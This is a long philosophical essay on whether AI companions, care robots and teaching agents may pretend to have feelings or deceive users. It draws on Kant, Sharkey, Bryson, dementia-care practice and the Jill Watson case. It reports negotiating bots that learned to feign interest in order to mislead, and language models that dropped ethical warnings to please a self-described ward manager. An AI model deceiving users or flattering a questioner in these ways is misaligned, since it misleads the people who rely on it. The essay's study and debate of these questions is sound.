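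An obvious objection is that people understand conventions. British buses returning to the depot display "Sorry, I'm not in service", and nobody supposes that the bus is sorry. But chatbots, unlike bus signs, answer questions, and as Weizenbaum saw with ELIZA, people make sense of a reply by supposing that someone had a reason for giving it. Designers can strengthen this impression without words. The robot dog AIBO reacted at once to a loud noise but paused before responding to some other things, as if it were thinking.

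Donath's point helps explain why people find it hard to ignore the pretence, but it doesn't show that the pretence wrongs them. For example, a traveller who briefly imagines someone thinking about trains, and then catches the right train, has not been wronged.

### Using people without their consent

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. *The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) explains why this rules out deception. On Korsgaard's reading, you use people as mere means if they couldn't possibly agree to what you are doing to them, and agreeing requires knowing what is going on and having some power to stop it. Suppose a man borrows money on a promise to repay it next week, which he doesn't intend to keep. If the lender knows this and hands over the money anyway, she is giving him the money rather than accepting his promise. Nobody can knowingly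 accept a false promise, so by making one he uses her as a mere means.

Applied to a companion app, the argument goes like this:

1. The operator displays "I missed you today" so that users will believe it and come back.
2. This works only on users who don't know what the operator is doing.
3. People can't agree to something that works only if they don't know about it.
4. Therefore the operator uses those users as mere means.

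Users who know the feeling is pretended are doing something different, such as paying to take part in a romantic story. The operator cannot defend the deception by saying that deceived users would have agreed if asked, because, as Korsgaard points out about deception in general, they never got the chance to choose.

Good intentions don't excuse the deception either. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard considers lies told for the hearer's own good. If such lies were wrong only because people usually know best what is good for them, an expert on the good life could tell these lies freely. Kantians instead hold that people have a right to decide what is good for them because their lives are their own. On this view, a nursing home that lets a resident believe a robot loves her has made a decision that belonged to her, even if it is correct that she is happier for it.

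This argument seems to condemn too much. *Lying, Deception and Kant* gives the example of a woman hiding in the bushes from a murderer with a shotgun. She props her hat on a stick so that he aims at the wrong spot. He can't agree to this, but she has told him nothing and betrayed no trust, and surely she does nothing wrong. Korsgaard can handle this case because she thinks Kant's ideal needs special principles for dealing with evil people. But those principles won't help with the surprise party, because the guest isn't evil and still can't agree in advance.

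*Never Merely as a Means* suggests a way to narrow the argument by treating a person's consent as relevant only if acting without it would violate a duty owed to that person. The argument then applies only if the operator owes users the truth about the companion's feelings. It plausibly does if it advertises a friend who cares and charges for the friendship, because it has invited users to rely on the claim. The maker of an obvious joke toy has not invited users to rely on such a claim.

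This narrower argument seems sound, but it applies only if a person or company has a purpose in using the greeting. If a language model produced the greeting, and nobody selected or kept it for its effect on users, then nobody is using them.

### Harm without ill will

Sharkey and Sharkey judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, so it can be wrong even if nobody had a bad purpose. They reject Sorell and Draper's view that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone in the deceiver's own interests. They argue that a robot that appears to care leads some people to believe that it does, especially young children and people with dementia, and that this belief can harm them. Makers who should have foreseen the harm are partly responsible for it.

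The possible harms vary. Children may come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them and puts up with their selfishness. An old person may tell a robot secrets without realising that a company could share them. Other harms arise because people overestimate what a robot understands. Someone might leave a child with a robot that can't tell whether the child is picking up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster.

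The Sharkeys admit that the evidence is thin. Leaving babies with robots as an experiment would be unethical, so they rely on evidence from children in Romanian orphanages who were deprived of human contact, and from Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys kept alone with artificial mothers of wire or cloth. But the orphans suffered from neglect, not deception. A robot nanny that pretended nothing would leave a baby just as deprived. The pretence would do harm by persuading the parents that the robot was an adequate substitute. Similarly, the Sharkeys fear that relatives will visit an old person less because they think a robot is meeting the need for company. In both cases someone other than the deceived person suffers most, so telling the user the truth wouldn't be enough.

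The argument condemns only harmful pretence, and the Sharkeys accept this. They regard some robot shows as harmless fun and cite evidence that Paro can improve people's well-being. For sensitive uses, such as the care of infants, they would make manufacturers prove that a robot does no psychological harm, much as drug companies must test their products. That requirement seems right for infants, but it is harder to justify for a lonely adult who understands the risk and wants to take it.

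### The fourth British principle and Prescott's objection

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK research funder, sponsored five principles of robotics. Boden and Bryson, who had both taken part in the Oxford forum, helped write them. According to the fourth principle, robots are manufactured artefacts that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be made transparent".

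Taken literally, the first part of the principle forbids only designs that both deceive and exploit vulnerable people. But Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, notes that some philosophers consider every robot companion deceptive. They could use the principle to argue that none is acceptable for vulnerable people. The council's own commentary is milder and allows that robot companions could give pleasure to people who can't keep a pet.

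Prescott, a Sheffield researcher who also directs a company that develops companion robots, thinks the principle relies on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a robot's emotions and intelligence can never be real. The other is that people will see a robot as a tool as long as nobody disguises it. He cites a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel in which people watched an animation of geometric shapes and mostly described them as persons, although nobody had hidden that they were shapes. He thinks viewers suspend disbelief as they do at the theatre, and that a person's emotional response to a robot can likewise be authentic without deception.

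This is a good objection to the second part of the principle. Learning how Cog worked didn't put off the children Turkle watched, so transparency may change very little. But the objection doesn't apply to the ban on exploitation, because a company can exploit people without deceiving them, as in the example of the supermarket companion. A better principle would forbid exploitation whether or not it involves deception.

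### Bryson on wasted care and misplaced blame

Bryson objects more to what people neglect when they treat machines as people. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she uses "slaves" to mean servants, a role she thinks robots can fill without dehumanising anyone. She argues that people have limited time and attention for social relationships, and that a machine that passes for a person takes up some of both without being owed any. So, other things being equal, that time and attention are wasted, and it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons.

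Bryson acknowledges that other things aren't always equal. Isolated old people are healthier with a dog, so some people might benefit from a strong attachment to a robot. Whether an hour with a companion app is wasted depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The user loses something if the app replaces a call to a sister, but perhaps nothing if it replaces television. Bryson suspects, though, that radio, television and computer games have already displaced much of social life.

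She doesn't object to people naming or petting their robots. Some people talk to their plants, she says, but they have relatives and neighbours who remind them that plants don't understand. The loneliest users of companion apps are the least likely to have people who do this for them.

Holding back sympathy for AI may also do harm. Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala, describes a paper in which Zimmerman, Janhonen and Beer urge people not to mistake AI for persons, but also warn that avoiding empathic responses to it could make people less sensitive to human beings in need. There is little evidence yet for either this worry or Bryson's.

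Her point about responsibility is stronger. Like Kneer, she worries that people will blame the robot and excuse the humans behind it. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, adapt a case from Wilks in which an old woman falls ill after a care robot gives her the wrong advice about dressing for the weather. Her family complains, and the company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The company should be held responsible for the advice, whatever the robot seemed to feel. Pretended affection makes matters worse if it leads the woman to forgive the robot, as she might forgive a friend, and never complain.

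### The one-sided relationship

Some people want a companion because it needs nothing from them. UnHerd's column *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes commenters who are delighted that an AI robot dog won't need feeding or cleaning up after and won't die. The columnist, who has a real dog, understands the appeal but regards the robot as a comfort designed around the consumer.

Sparrow had already argued that a pet's demands are a large part of why people become involved with it. He noted that designers programmed robot pets to sulk and ask for attention, and he doubted that they could make a pet that was both engaging and undemanding. "I missed you today" is an attempt to be both, because it suggests a need that the user can ignore without anyone suffering.

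The argument from reciprocity starts from the claim, which Nyholm and colleagues attribute to Robert and Linda Sparrow, that a relationship is meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern for each other. If a machine can't, its relationship with the user isn't meaningful in this sense. Van Wynsberghe adds that the machine's apparent reciprocity is meant to make people accept it, so the relationship rests on deception. In *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at Tübingen, applies this argument to conversation. People in conversation expect each other to mean what they say. She argues that a companion agent benefits from that expectation, while the company behind it wants to keep the conversation going to learn more about the user.

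But people value many one-sided relationships. They love authors who have never heard of them, and they keep talking to dead spouses. If users know that a relationship is one-sided and have others that aren't, it is hard to see how this one wrongs them. At most, it lacks something that a friendship has. The complaint is really about deception if users don't know the relationship is one-sided, and about harm if the app crowds out their friends.

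Pretended sacrifices can take advantage of reciprocity, people's feeling that they should return favours. If an app appears to have waited up for its user, the user may feel obliged to stay and talk, or to renew a subscription. The "waiting" involved no sacrifice, but the user gives up time or money in return, and the company collects the money. This is a good reason to object to pretended sacrifices, but it doesn't apply to a cheerful "Good morning".

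### Trust in other people

Pretended feeling might also affect people who never use a companion agent. Korsgaard's explanation of why false promises would defeat their own purpose if everyone made them suggests how. People believe what they hear because speakers usually say what they think, so if every borrower lied, lenders would stop believing promises. Similarly, "I missed you" matters between friends because they usually mean it. If people hear it daily from programs that don't miss anyone, they may give it less weight when a friend says it. This would harm the friend, who never agreed to the pretence, so the user's consent wouldn't settle whether the pretence is acceptable.

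However, people are good at treating different situations differently. Korsgaard says that jokes contain false statements but don't deceive anyone, because listeners don't expect the truth from them. Recorded messages have told callers for decades that their bank values them, and this doesn't seem to have made people doubt their friends' affection. The danger is greater where people can't tell whether a human is speaking. Nyholm and colleagues suggest that chatbots could weaken people's ability to distinguish sentient beings from machines, and Heesen mentions AI clones of politicians that address voters in their own dialects. So far the harm is a prediction, and it is a better reason to label machines than to forbid them to sound affectionate.

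### If the agent does feel something

Most of these arguments assume that the agent feels nothing. Prescott thinks this is too confident a claim about all future machines. He points out that Giulio Tononi's leading theory of consciousness ties it to the integration of information and doesn't necessarily require a biological brain. In 2017 Prescott still regarded most robots as little more than tools. Danaher would need less evidence than most, because he thinks consistently loving behaviour is enough to justify a belief in love.

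Sparrow says that his arguments would no longer apply if someone created a robot with a real personality, and that there would then presumably be nothing wrong with loving it. He concedes too much, because an agent might have some inner states without having the one it claims, just as a person who has feelings can still lie about having missed someone. His argument should stop applying only to the feelings that the agent really has.

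The Kantian argument could still apply even if the agent had really missed the user, because the operator could be concealing why it displays the greeting. The Sharkeys' argument would hardly change, since a companion that truly cares can still give bad advice or keep someone away from their friends.

Bryson's argument would change the most if the machine had feelings, because attention given to a being with feelings would not necessarily be wasted. She answers that builders have a duty not to make robots to which people have any obligations. She says they should back up a robot's memory elsewhere and make its body replaceable, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates between saving the robot and saving a person.

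Requiring every agent to deny having feelings would also be risky. If an agent did have feelings, the disclaimer would itself be deceptive and would encourage people to mistreat the agent. Prescott takes this danger seriously, citing Thomas Metzinger's warning that people could unknowingly build machines that suffer.

### Which kinds of pretence are wrong

Only Sparrow's argument and the Kantian one condemn a pretence regardless of its consequences, and both require that someone is deceived. Donath's point applies to nearly all first-person speech but doesn't show that any of it is wrong. The arguments from harm, wasted attention and public trust depend on how the pretence affects people, and the objection to exploitation depends on how the operator uses it.

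Suppose a widower knows that his app can't miss him, but enjoys being told that it did, and still sees his friends. These arguments give him little to complain about. If he believes the greeting and is happier for it, Sparrow would object, and so would a Kantian if the operator was counting on his belief. The Sharkeys would object only if the belief was likely to harm him or others. Suppose instead that he doesn't believe the greeting, but the operator has learned that he spends most on the anniversary of his wife's death and sends the greeting that day. The operator is exploiting his grief, but the widower isn't deceived, so Sparrow's argument doesn't apply, and neither does the fourth British principle if read literally.

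## Arguments that some deception is permissible

Defenders of deception by machines make three main arguments: that it can benefit the person deceived, that users have agreed to take part in a fiction, and that under social norms, people should not rely on certain statements. The argument from benefit is the strongest, because it can apply even when someone ends up with a false belief. The other two work mainly where nobody is fooled. The argument from norms has the further problem that chatbots are too new to have many settled norms.

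### Deceiving people for their own good

In the 1960s, electronic telephone exchanges sometimes misdialled, and engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message (Pacific Standard, *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*). Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and dialled again. The computer scientist Eytan Adar heard about this as a student and later collected hundreds of deceptive designs. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) complained that researchers had concentrated on eradicating malicious deception and ignored the useful kind. They defined benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer".

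The last five words of that definition allow deception that mostly benefits the deceiver. The telephone company kept its reputation for never making mistakes, while callers gained little and wrongly felt clumsy. The Prindle Institute (2016), which writes about ethics, describes a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed dummy thermostats, which cut service calls by over 75%. A psychologist called the false sense of control mildly therapeutic, but the employer saves the money and cold workers stay cold. The thermostats seem to fit the industrial designer Dieter Rams's view, recounted in the University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*, that dishonesty was a shortcut for designers who wanted people to accept a product without doing the hard work of good design.

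Deception is easier to defend when it serves a goal the person already has. Some rehabilitation patients have learned to think of themselves as weak and stop too early, so researchers have tried using a robot that under-reports how hard these patients are pushing to get them to push harder.

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) tested whether such deceptions work. They asked 34 older adults (average age 69) to sort pills into weekly organisers while a recording read out lists of letters and asked for the third letter from the end. A small humanoid robot responded to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. The gestures were always accurate for half of the participants, but for the other half, the robot began to celebrate wrong answers after they had made a few mistakes.

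The deceived participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. They answered an average of 5.3 of the ten questions correctly, against 6.6 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shim and Arkin suggest that the false praise motivated people. But the participants may have reported less effort because they tried less hard, which would be a bad result in rehabilitation. The robot that under-reports force gets patients to work harder, whereas false praise may lead them to think they have done enough.

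The main objection to the argument from benefit is that the deceiver decides what counts as a benefit. Pacific Standard notes that the idea of benevolent deception seems to come from medicine, where doctors have more knowledge and power than their patients. Technology companies have the same advantages over their users, and usually something to sell as well. Guidance on affective systems from IEEE, an engineers' association, tries to deal with this problem. It allows a machine to deceive someone for that person's benefit, but says the designer must justify the deception and an outside authority should certify the justification, a demanding process that few companion app companies would want to go through.

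### Dementia care

The argument from benefit is most persuasive in dementia care. Studies cited in *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* found that more than 90% of carers occasionally lie to the people they look after. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* explains that someone with dementia may ask after a dead relative, and the truth can cause major distress. Many professional carers admit to lying for this reason, even when it goes against their codes of practice. *A practical guide to lying for care staff*, by Murray, Hill, James and colleagues, advises staff on what to do when a resident is living in a "time-shifted reality", such as an earlier part of their life.

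One of the bus stops in the title stands outside a home for old people in Düsseldorf. It has a bench and an official-looking sign, but no bus ever comes. Residents who want to go home sit down and wait, and after a while someone invites them back inside. Defenders say this is kinder than restraining or sedating them, while critics say it deliberately deceives people who are least able to see through it.

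Many writers on dementia care accept some deception but rank its forms. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy by Dresser that ranges from distracting people or changing the subject to outright lies. Dresser allows lies only as a last resort, to protect someone from physical or psychological harm. In one example of a very mild deception, a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye told her that he was going shopping, and she stayed calm because she expected him back soon.

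*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) describes a stricter German position paper from 2019. The position paper accepts "fictional worlds" such as the bus stop only if they make a particular person feel better in a particular situation, no other suitable option is available, and the main aim isn't to save staff trouble. It rejects standardised schemes and requires staff to keep reviewing what they do.

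Staff who ask a chatbot for advice may not hear about such conditions. Kolb asked four language models five questions about fake bus stops, five times each. A separate run of one of those models checked the answers for seven points, such as whether they mentioned the deception or recommended honest alternatives first. The models averaged between 5.2 and 7 points when the question was neutral, but between 0.2 and 4 when the questioner claimed to be an experienced ward manager whose team was in favour. The fall may be partly because the ward manager asked for help installing a bus stop while the neutral questioner asked what experts thought of them, although a warning is most useful to someone about to install one.

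Professionals disagree about whether robots may deceive people with dementia. Care staff interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* went along with residents who talked about a robot as a real animal, and cared more about the residents' wellbeing than about the deception. But in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, a doctor felt that using robots somehow deceived people. *Robots Like Me* defends the robots by arguing that human carers don't always feel the care they show either, so it may be enough for a robot to behave as if it cared. It's also unclear how often robots deceive residents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using robots and couldn't establish which features of a robot mislead them.

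*How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* raises a simpler objection. Even if robots become lifelike enough to deceive people with dementia, the deception would hardly be justified, because care homes could provide more human care instead. This is a valid criticism of a home that buys robots to cut staff, but it doesn't help the lone carer on a night shift who has to say something to a crying resident. It also shows how easily "there was no alternative" becomes an excuse, since a home that employs too few people will never have one.

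### Consent and fiction

A user who invents a boyfriend on a companion app seems to be in a different position from a resident at a fake bus stop, because the user chose the character, perhaps wrote his life story, and knows that he is made up. In 1993 the software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared designing interfaces to stage magic. A magician appears to have supernatural powers during the show but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre. Tognazzini thought that a computer may likewise play a warm and intelligent character as long as its makers are honest that it is a machine.

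Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, finds this attractive but thinks it makes the audience too passive. Because someone who talks to a companion chatbot writes half of the dialogue, he regards designers and users as co-performers who create a story together, with the machine playing a lesser part. He would ask whether the performance is good for the people in it, rather than whether the machine's emotions are real. For example, friendship with a robot might be acceptable for adults but not for young children. Designers are responsible for the stories their products make possible, and users share that responsibility because they help tell the stories.

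This argument is a useful corrective to the idea that every affectionate user is a victim, but a user may stop treating the performance as a performance. Suppose a woman creates a boyfriend character and for some months enjoys the romance as she would a novel. Gradually, she comes to think that he minds when she is out. She then turns down a job with long shifts because she thinks he would be lonely.

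According to Coeckelbergh, a performance of emotion succeeds when the user experiences emotions and not the mere appearance of them. By that standard, the companion's performance succeeded very well. Coeckelbergh can still criticise it because losing the job was bad for the woman, but he can't easily account for why she lost it, which is that she falsely believed the companion would be lonely. He does see a problem if someone claimed that the machine had emotions and the performance later fails. But it's hard to see what is wrong with that claim unless it was false, and he wanted to drop the question of whether it was. It also seems harsh to hold her partly responsible if the app kept telling her how long the evenings were without her.

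Tognazzini's rule deals with her case better. At the end of a play the lights go up, and if someone in the audience has a heart attack, the actors stop acting. A companion app has no closing time, so the user's original agreement to the fiction becomes less and less reliable as evidence of what she believes now. To follow the rule, the app would have to break character when she sincerely asked whether he'd be lonely, or when she was about to make a decision that depended on the answer.

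Agreeing to a fiction also doesn't mean agreeing to false statements about the real world. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a case from a Fudan University study of 26 people who had talked for at least a month to simulations of dead relatives or friends. One woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't remember this, and although she knew she was talking to a machine and had built the character herself, she had no way of finding out whether it had happened.

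People can sometimes consent to real deception in advance. They can't agree to a particular lie while they are being told it, as Korsgaard's argument about false promises shows, but they can agree beforehand to be misled in a certain way. A runner, for example, can ask a trainer to cover the treadmill's display and not to say how fast it is going. *Would You Lie To Me Bot* (Braun, Mahabaleshwar and colleagues, 2020) describes a virtual agent that deceives decision-makers in a controlled way to improve their decisions. A committee could vote to use such an agent and then not know which of its statements to believe, and that uncertainty might be good for the committee. Such consent covers only what people knew they were agreeing to, so a user who chose a romantic character hasn't agreed to let the company find out when she is loneliest.

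### Lies that nobody is supposed to believe

In 2017, researchers at Facebook reported that their negotiating programs had learned to feign interest in items that had no value to them, so they could later "compromise" by conceding those items. Nobody had designed the programs to do this. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021) argues that it isn't always wrong for AI to lie.

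The paper's main example is a used-car sale. The dealer says that nobody could buy this car in the area for less than $25,000, and the customer says that her budget is $20,000. Both are lying, but neither does anything wrong, because in an American price negotiation neither invites the other to trust such figures. But if the customer asks about the airbags and the dealer falsely says that mechanics have just certified them, he does wrong, because buyers are entitled to trust what dealers say about safety. A lie is unethical if, given local conventions, the hearer can rationally think that the speaker is inviting trust. The same price bluff might therefore be wrong in Scandinavia, where, according to the paper, negotiators expect each other to be open from the start.

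Honesty can even do harm where people expect bluffing. In another example, the dealer truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest price. The customer assumes this is an opening offer and suggests $26,000. The dealer repeats the $32,000 price, and the customer leaves feeling slighted.

The paper supports the argument with a simple economic model. A sales chatbot exaggerates a car's value by *b* dollars, and customers give what it says a weight of α, a number between 0 and 1. Each extra dollar of exaggeration raises the customer's estimate by α dollars but also has an expected cost, such as damage to the company's reputation. The company therefore exaggerates until the expected cost of one more dollar of exaggeration equals α. Customers who know how much chatbots exaggerate aren't fooled, because they subtract *b* from the value they hear and get the right one. A chatbot that never exaggerated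 would put its company at a disadvantage, because customers would subtract *b* from its figures too.

The conclusion depends on whether customers know *b*. Experienced car buyers may have a good idea of it, but a first-time user of a companion app doesn't know how much to subtract from "I love you". The paper concedes that people might trust a negotiating chatbot on every subject, including price, and that only surveys can settle this. The two cases also differ because both sides in a car sale can bluff, while users of companion apps mostly tell the truth about their feelings because they see no reason not to.

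This defence counts against companion apps, because a company that advertises its app as a friend who cares invites trust as plainly as the dealer who talks about airbags.

### What the public thinks

If permissibility depends partly on what people expect, it makes sense to ask them. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) recruited 498 people online for *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* and gave each person one of three short stories, which matched Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception. Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive it was, and said how they would justify it.

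| What the robot does | Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday rental | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Tells a co-worker that carrying a couch will leave it sore | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

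People regarded the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness as about equally deceptive, but approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence, so they don't condemn a behaviour merely because they think it deceptive. In Maria's case, 58% gave a common type of justification, usually that the lie prevented harm or spared her feelings. Only about a quarter did so in each of the other two cases. Most people who read about the secret filming also blamed someone other than the robot, usually the owner of the house.

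These results don't show whether people mind pretended feelings more than lies about the world, because each kind of deception appeared in only one story and the stories differed in other ways. The lie to Maria was for her own good, while the robot that complained about the couch got out of carrying it, and another worker had to take its place. People might have objected just as much to a robot that lied about the stock to avoid work, and they might not have objected to one that pretended to be cheerful.

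The story about Maria also made lying look almost unavoidable. In it, the robot had to reply, Maria would probably ask again if it didn't, and it couldn't consult her doctor every time. The story never mentioned that the robot could change the subject. Opinions still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points around that average of 22.7. Shim and Arkin's older participants were similarly undecided. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 3.24 to the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the statement that it should always be honest.

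Approval is good evidence about norms, and on the trust-based account norms help determine which lies are wrong. It also gives some idea of what people would accept for themselves later in life. But it can't show that a deception is permissible, because the people who approve aren't the ones being deceived. Rosero's participants were 37 on average and had nothing to lose from the lie to Maria. A majority can also approve of something unjust, or approve of a lie because nobody has told them about an honest alternative.

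### Five tests

The good points in these defences can be turned into five tests for a proposed deception:

1. **Whose benefit?** It should serve the person deceived. If the operator gains too, it should be clear that the deception would be worth having without that gain.
2. **Prior consent.** The person should have agreed, while able to, that others might mislead them in this way.
3. **Endorsement once told.** The person should be likely to approve on finding out. Operators can often check this by telling some users and asking them.
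4. **No honest alternative.** Nothing truthful should work about as well, including things that cost more staff time.
5. **Reversibility.** If the deception turns out to be a mistake, it should be possible to undo it without lasting harm.

Consent is the most important of the five tests. The runner who asked for the covered treadmill doesn't have to show that no honest training method would have worked. Without consent, a deception should pass all four other tests, and likely endorsement is not a full substitute because the person never got to choose. The dummy thermostats fail the first, second and fourth tests. A surprise party usually does well on the other tests, but the guest hasn't consented, so people should be careful about throwing one for someone who hates surprises.

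### What a companion should tell Maria

Suppose Maria asks her care companion where her husband Steven is. He died three years ago, and she has forgotten.

A lie could clearly benefit Maria by sparing her the news of his death. But telling her that he'll be home soon might not, because she may refuse to eat until he comes, or go out to meet him. The test also depends on why the companion lies. If it lies because the home wants a quiet ward or the company wants longer conversations, the lie is no longer mainly for her benefit.

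Maria might have consented early in her illness, for example by writing that nobody should keep telling her that Steven was dead. Few people leave such instructions. Wang and colleagues note that other people commonly make these decisions for people with dementia without involving them. Without instructions, those who know Maria have to judge what she would endorse. They may know that she hated being humoured, or that she took the news calmly last time. The studies cited in *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* offer some guidance. People with dementia were reluctant to accept lies but thought some acceptable to prevent distress or keep someone safe.

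In *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, Dreiman considers two 85-year-olds who ask a care robot when their long-dead mothers are coming to visit. Sally has a sharp mind and is joking, so the robot should tell her the truth. Sam has dementia, and the truth would make him depressed and angry. Dreiman thinks the robot could be justified in deceiving Sam, but only after trying to avoid the question or change the subject. Dreiman rules out deception, however confused the person is, when the answer could greatly affect their care, such as an answer about surgery.

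So the companion could ask Maria how she and Steven met, or say that she seems to be missing him. This is still a form of deception, because it lets her go on believing that he is alive, but the companion says nothing false and responds to what may be behind her question. If she keeps asking and becomes frightened, the companion should call a person if one is available.

Reversibility is harder to judge. Maria may forget the answer within minutes, and then little needs undoing. But if she realizes in a clearer moment that the companion lied, she may stop trusting it when it reminds her to take her pills. And nobody can undo an accident she has while out looking for Steven.

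A lie is therefore permissible if Maria is distressed, gentler answers have failed, no one can come, and people who know her have decided beforehand that she would prefer it. The lie should be vague and give her nothing to wait for, and those people should keep checking whether it still helps. A manufacturer couldn't meet these conditions by programming every companion to say that dead husbands are at work, which is the kind of standardised scheme that the German position paper rejects. The conditions also wouldn't justify having the companion add that it misses Steven too.

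## Teaching agents that pretend, and whether pretending helps

When a French teacher plays a waiter who doesn't understand English, the whole class knows the teacher is pretending, and the students still have to order lunch in French. Teaching agents often pretend too, but their students don't always know. Most students, unlike Maria, could hear the truth without distress, so designers who mislead them need a different justification. They usually argue that students learn more this way, which experiments can test.

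An agent may pass as a human staff member, pretend not to know the subject, or give students false or incomplete information about their work.

### Jill Watson

In 2014 Georgia Tech began offering its master's degree in computer science online. A course on knowledge-based AI grew to 300 or more students, who might live in any time zone. In the autumn of 2016 they made over 12,000 contributions to the class forum, while on-campus students made fewer than 2,000. Many of the online students' questions were routine, such as those about deadlines and page limits. Ashok Goel, who usually taught the course, worked with colleagues on a program called Jill Watson that could answer questions similar to those from earlier classes. In *Jill Watson Doesn't Care if You're Pregnant*, Eicher, Polepeddi and Goel (2017) explain how they introduced the program and why they kept it secret.

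The team added the program to the teaching staff in the spring term of 2016 without telling the students what it was. They wanted to know whether its answers would seem authentic enough that students wouldn't suspect it. Because the experiment involved deceiving people, the team got permission from the university's ethics board. A human reviewed every answer before it appeared, until the team trusted the program to be accurate. At the end of term the students learned that one of their assistants was a program, built with the methods they had been studying. Their reactions were very positive, and after several more terms Eicher and colleagues had still not received a negative one.

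Hiding the program took more work once people knew that it existed. It got a new name each term, sometimes a man's and sometimes a woman's. The human assistants used pseudonyms so that students couldn't find the program by looking everyone up in the university directory. At the end of each term, the students voted on which assistants were programs and discussed what had given them away before the instructors revealed the answer.

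The team had several reasons for the secrecy. Students are used to asking people for help, and if they knew they were writing to a program, they might waste effort phrasing questions to suit it, as early users of search engines did. Knowing would also have biased their judgment of how authentic the answers were. The deception gave students a term's practice at spotting bots, and those who went on to build bots would know what it was like to deal with one unknowingly. Nearly all of them were also graduate students in computer science who had chosen a course on AI, so they were well placed to understand what had happened.

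The argument about natural questions is weaker than it looks. Eicher and colleagues cite research by Nass and Moon which found that people tend to treat a computer as human even when they know it isn't. Students might therefore have asked their questions in the same way if they had been told about the program. The team answers that nobody knows how reliable or complete this effect is. That is fair, but they could have tested it by telling students about the program in some academic terms but not others and comparing the questions, and they report no such comparison.

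The research argument is better, because researchers can't test whether students become suspicious if they warn them first. But it justifies an experiment, not a permanent practice. A teacher can also help students practice spotting bots without keeping the bots secret, by announcing on the first day that some of the assistants are programs and inviting the class to work out which.

The ethics board's permission did not replace the students' consent. Boards sometimes approve deception when the risk is low, as it was here because the answers were accurate and mostly about logistics. But the students of 2016 had signed up for a course, and nobody had asked them whether they would also take part in an experiment. Their good-humoured reaction counts in the team's favour, because one test of whether a deception is permissible is whether the people deceived would be likely to approve on finding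 out. It counts for less because the people who taught them made the announcement, and a student who felt foolish had little to gain from saying so.

By 2017, however, new students were well aware that some of the course's assistants were programs, according to Eicher and colleagues, and anyone who hadn't heard would soon see classmates speculating about it. A student who enrols knowing this has consented in advance, like the runner with the covered treadmill. The remaining objection is that some students found out only after enrolling, which a sentence in the course description would fix.

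The secrecy could also make a software fault look like an insult. When the team taught the program to reply to students' introductions, they found that it could respond specifically to a student about to become a father for the first time, but not to one who wrote "I'm pregnant". It had learned from earlier introductions, and fewer than 14% of the students in the degree programme were women. The team had no solid data on how much this affected anyone. But a student who thought a human assistant had congratulated the expectant father and ignored her would have reason to feel snubbed, while one who knew she was writing to a program would probably blame the software.

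The team decided against deception when they built a new version for an introductory programming course open to the public. Those students were mostly new to computing, had expressed no interest in AI, and had little or no human help. The new agent, Noelle King, announced that it was a product of the programming language they were learning, and told them where to report wrong or confusing answers. The other agent was still hidden in 2017. Being open allowed Noelle King to warn students about its own mistakes in every post, which would have looked odd from a supposed human.

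### Agents that play the pupil

A teachable agent plays the pupil, so that the student learns by teaching it. *Affective Teachable Agent in Virtual Learning Environment* (Borjigin, 2015) traces the idea to research on peer teaching. In an experiment by Bargh and Schul, people who studied a text to teach it did better on a quiz than people who studied it for themselves. Teaching makes people organise what they know, take responsibility for deciding what matters, and reflect on whether their explanations worked.

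Teaching a program can apparently produce some of the same benefits as teaching a person. The protégé effect is the tendency of students to put more effort into learning when they have to teach an agent than when they learn only for themselves. Månsson and Haake, in *Teaching without learning*, credit the concept to a 2009 paper by Chase and colleagues.

How much a teachable agent pretends depends on how it works. In Betty's Brain, a system from Stanford and Vanderbilt universities, the student draws a concept map, a diagram of ideas and the links between them. The program, Betty, answers questions by searching that map. If the student draws a link stating that fish produce oxygen, Betty will get questions about fish wrong. Giving the program a name and calling it a pupil involves some make-believe, but its mistakes are real, and they show the student where the map is faulty.

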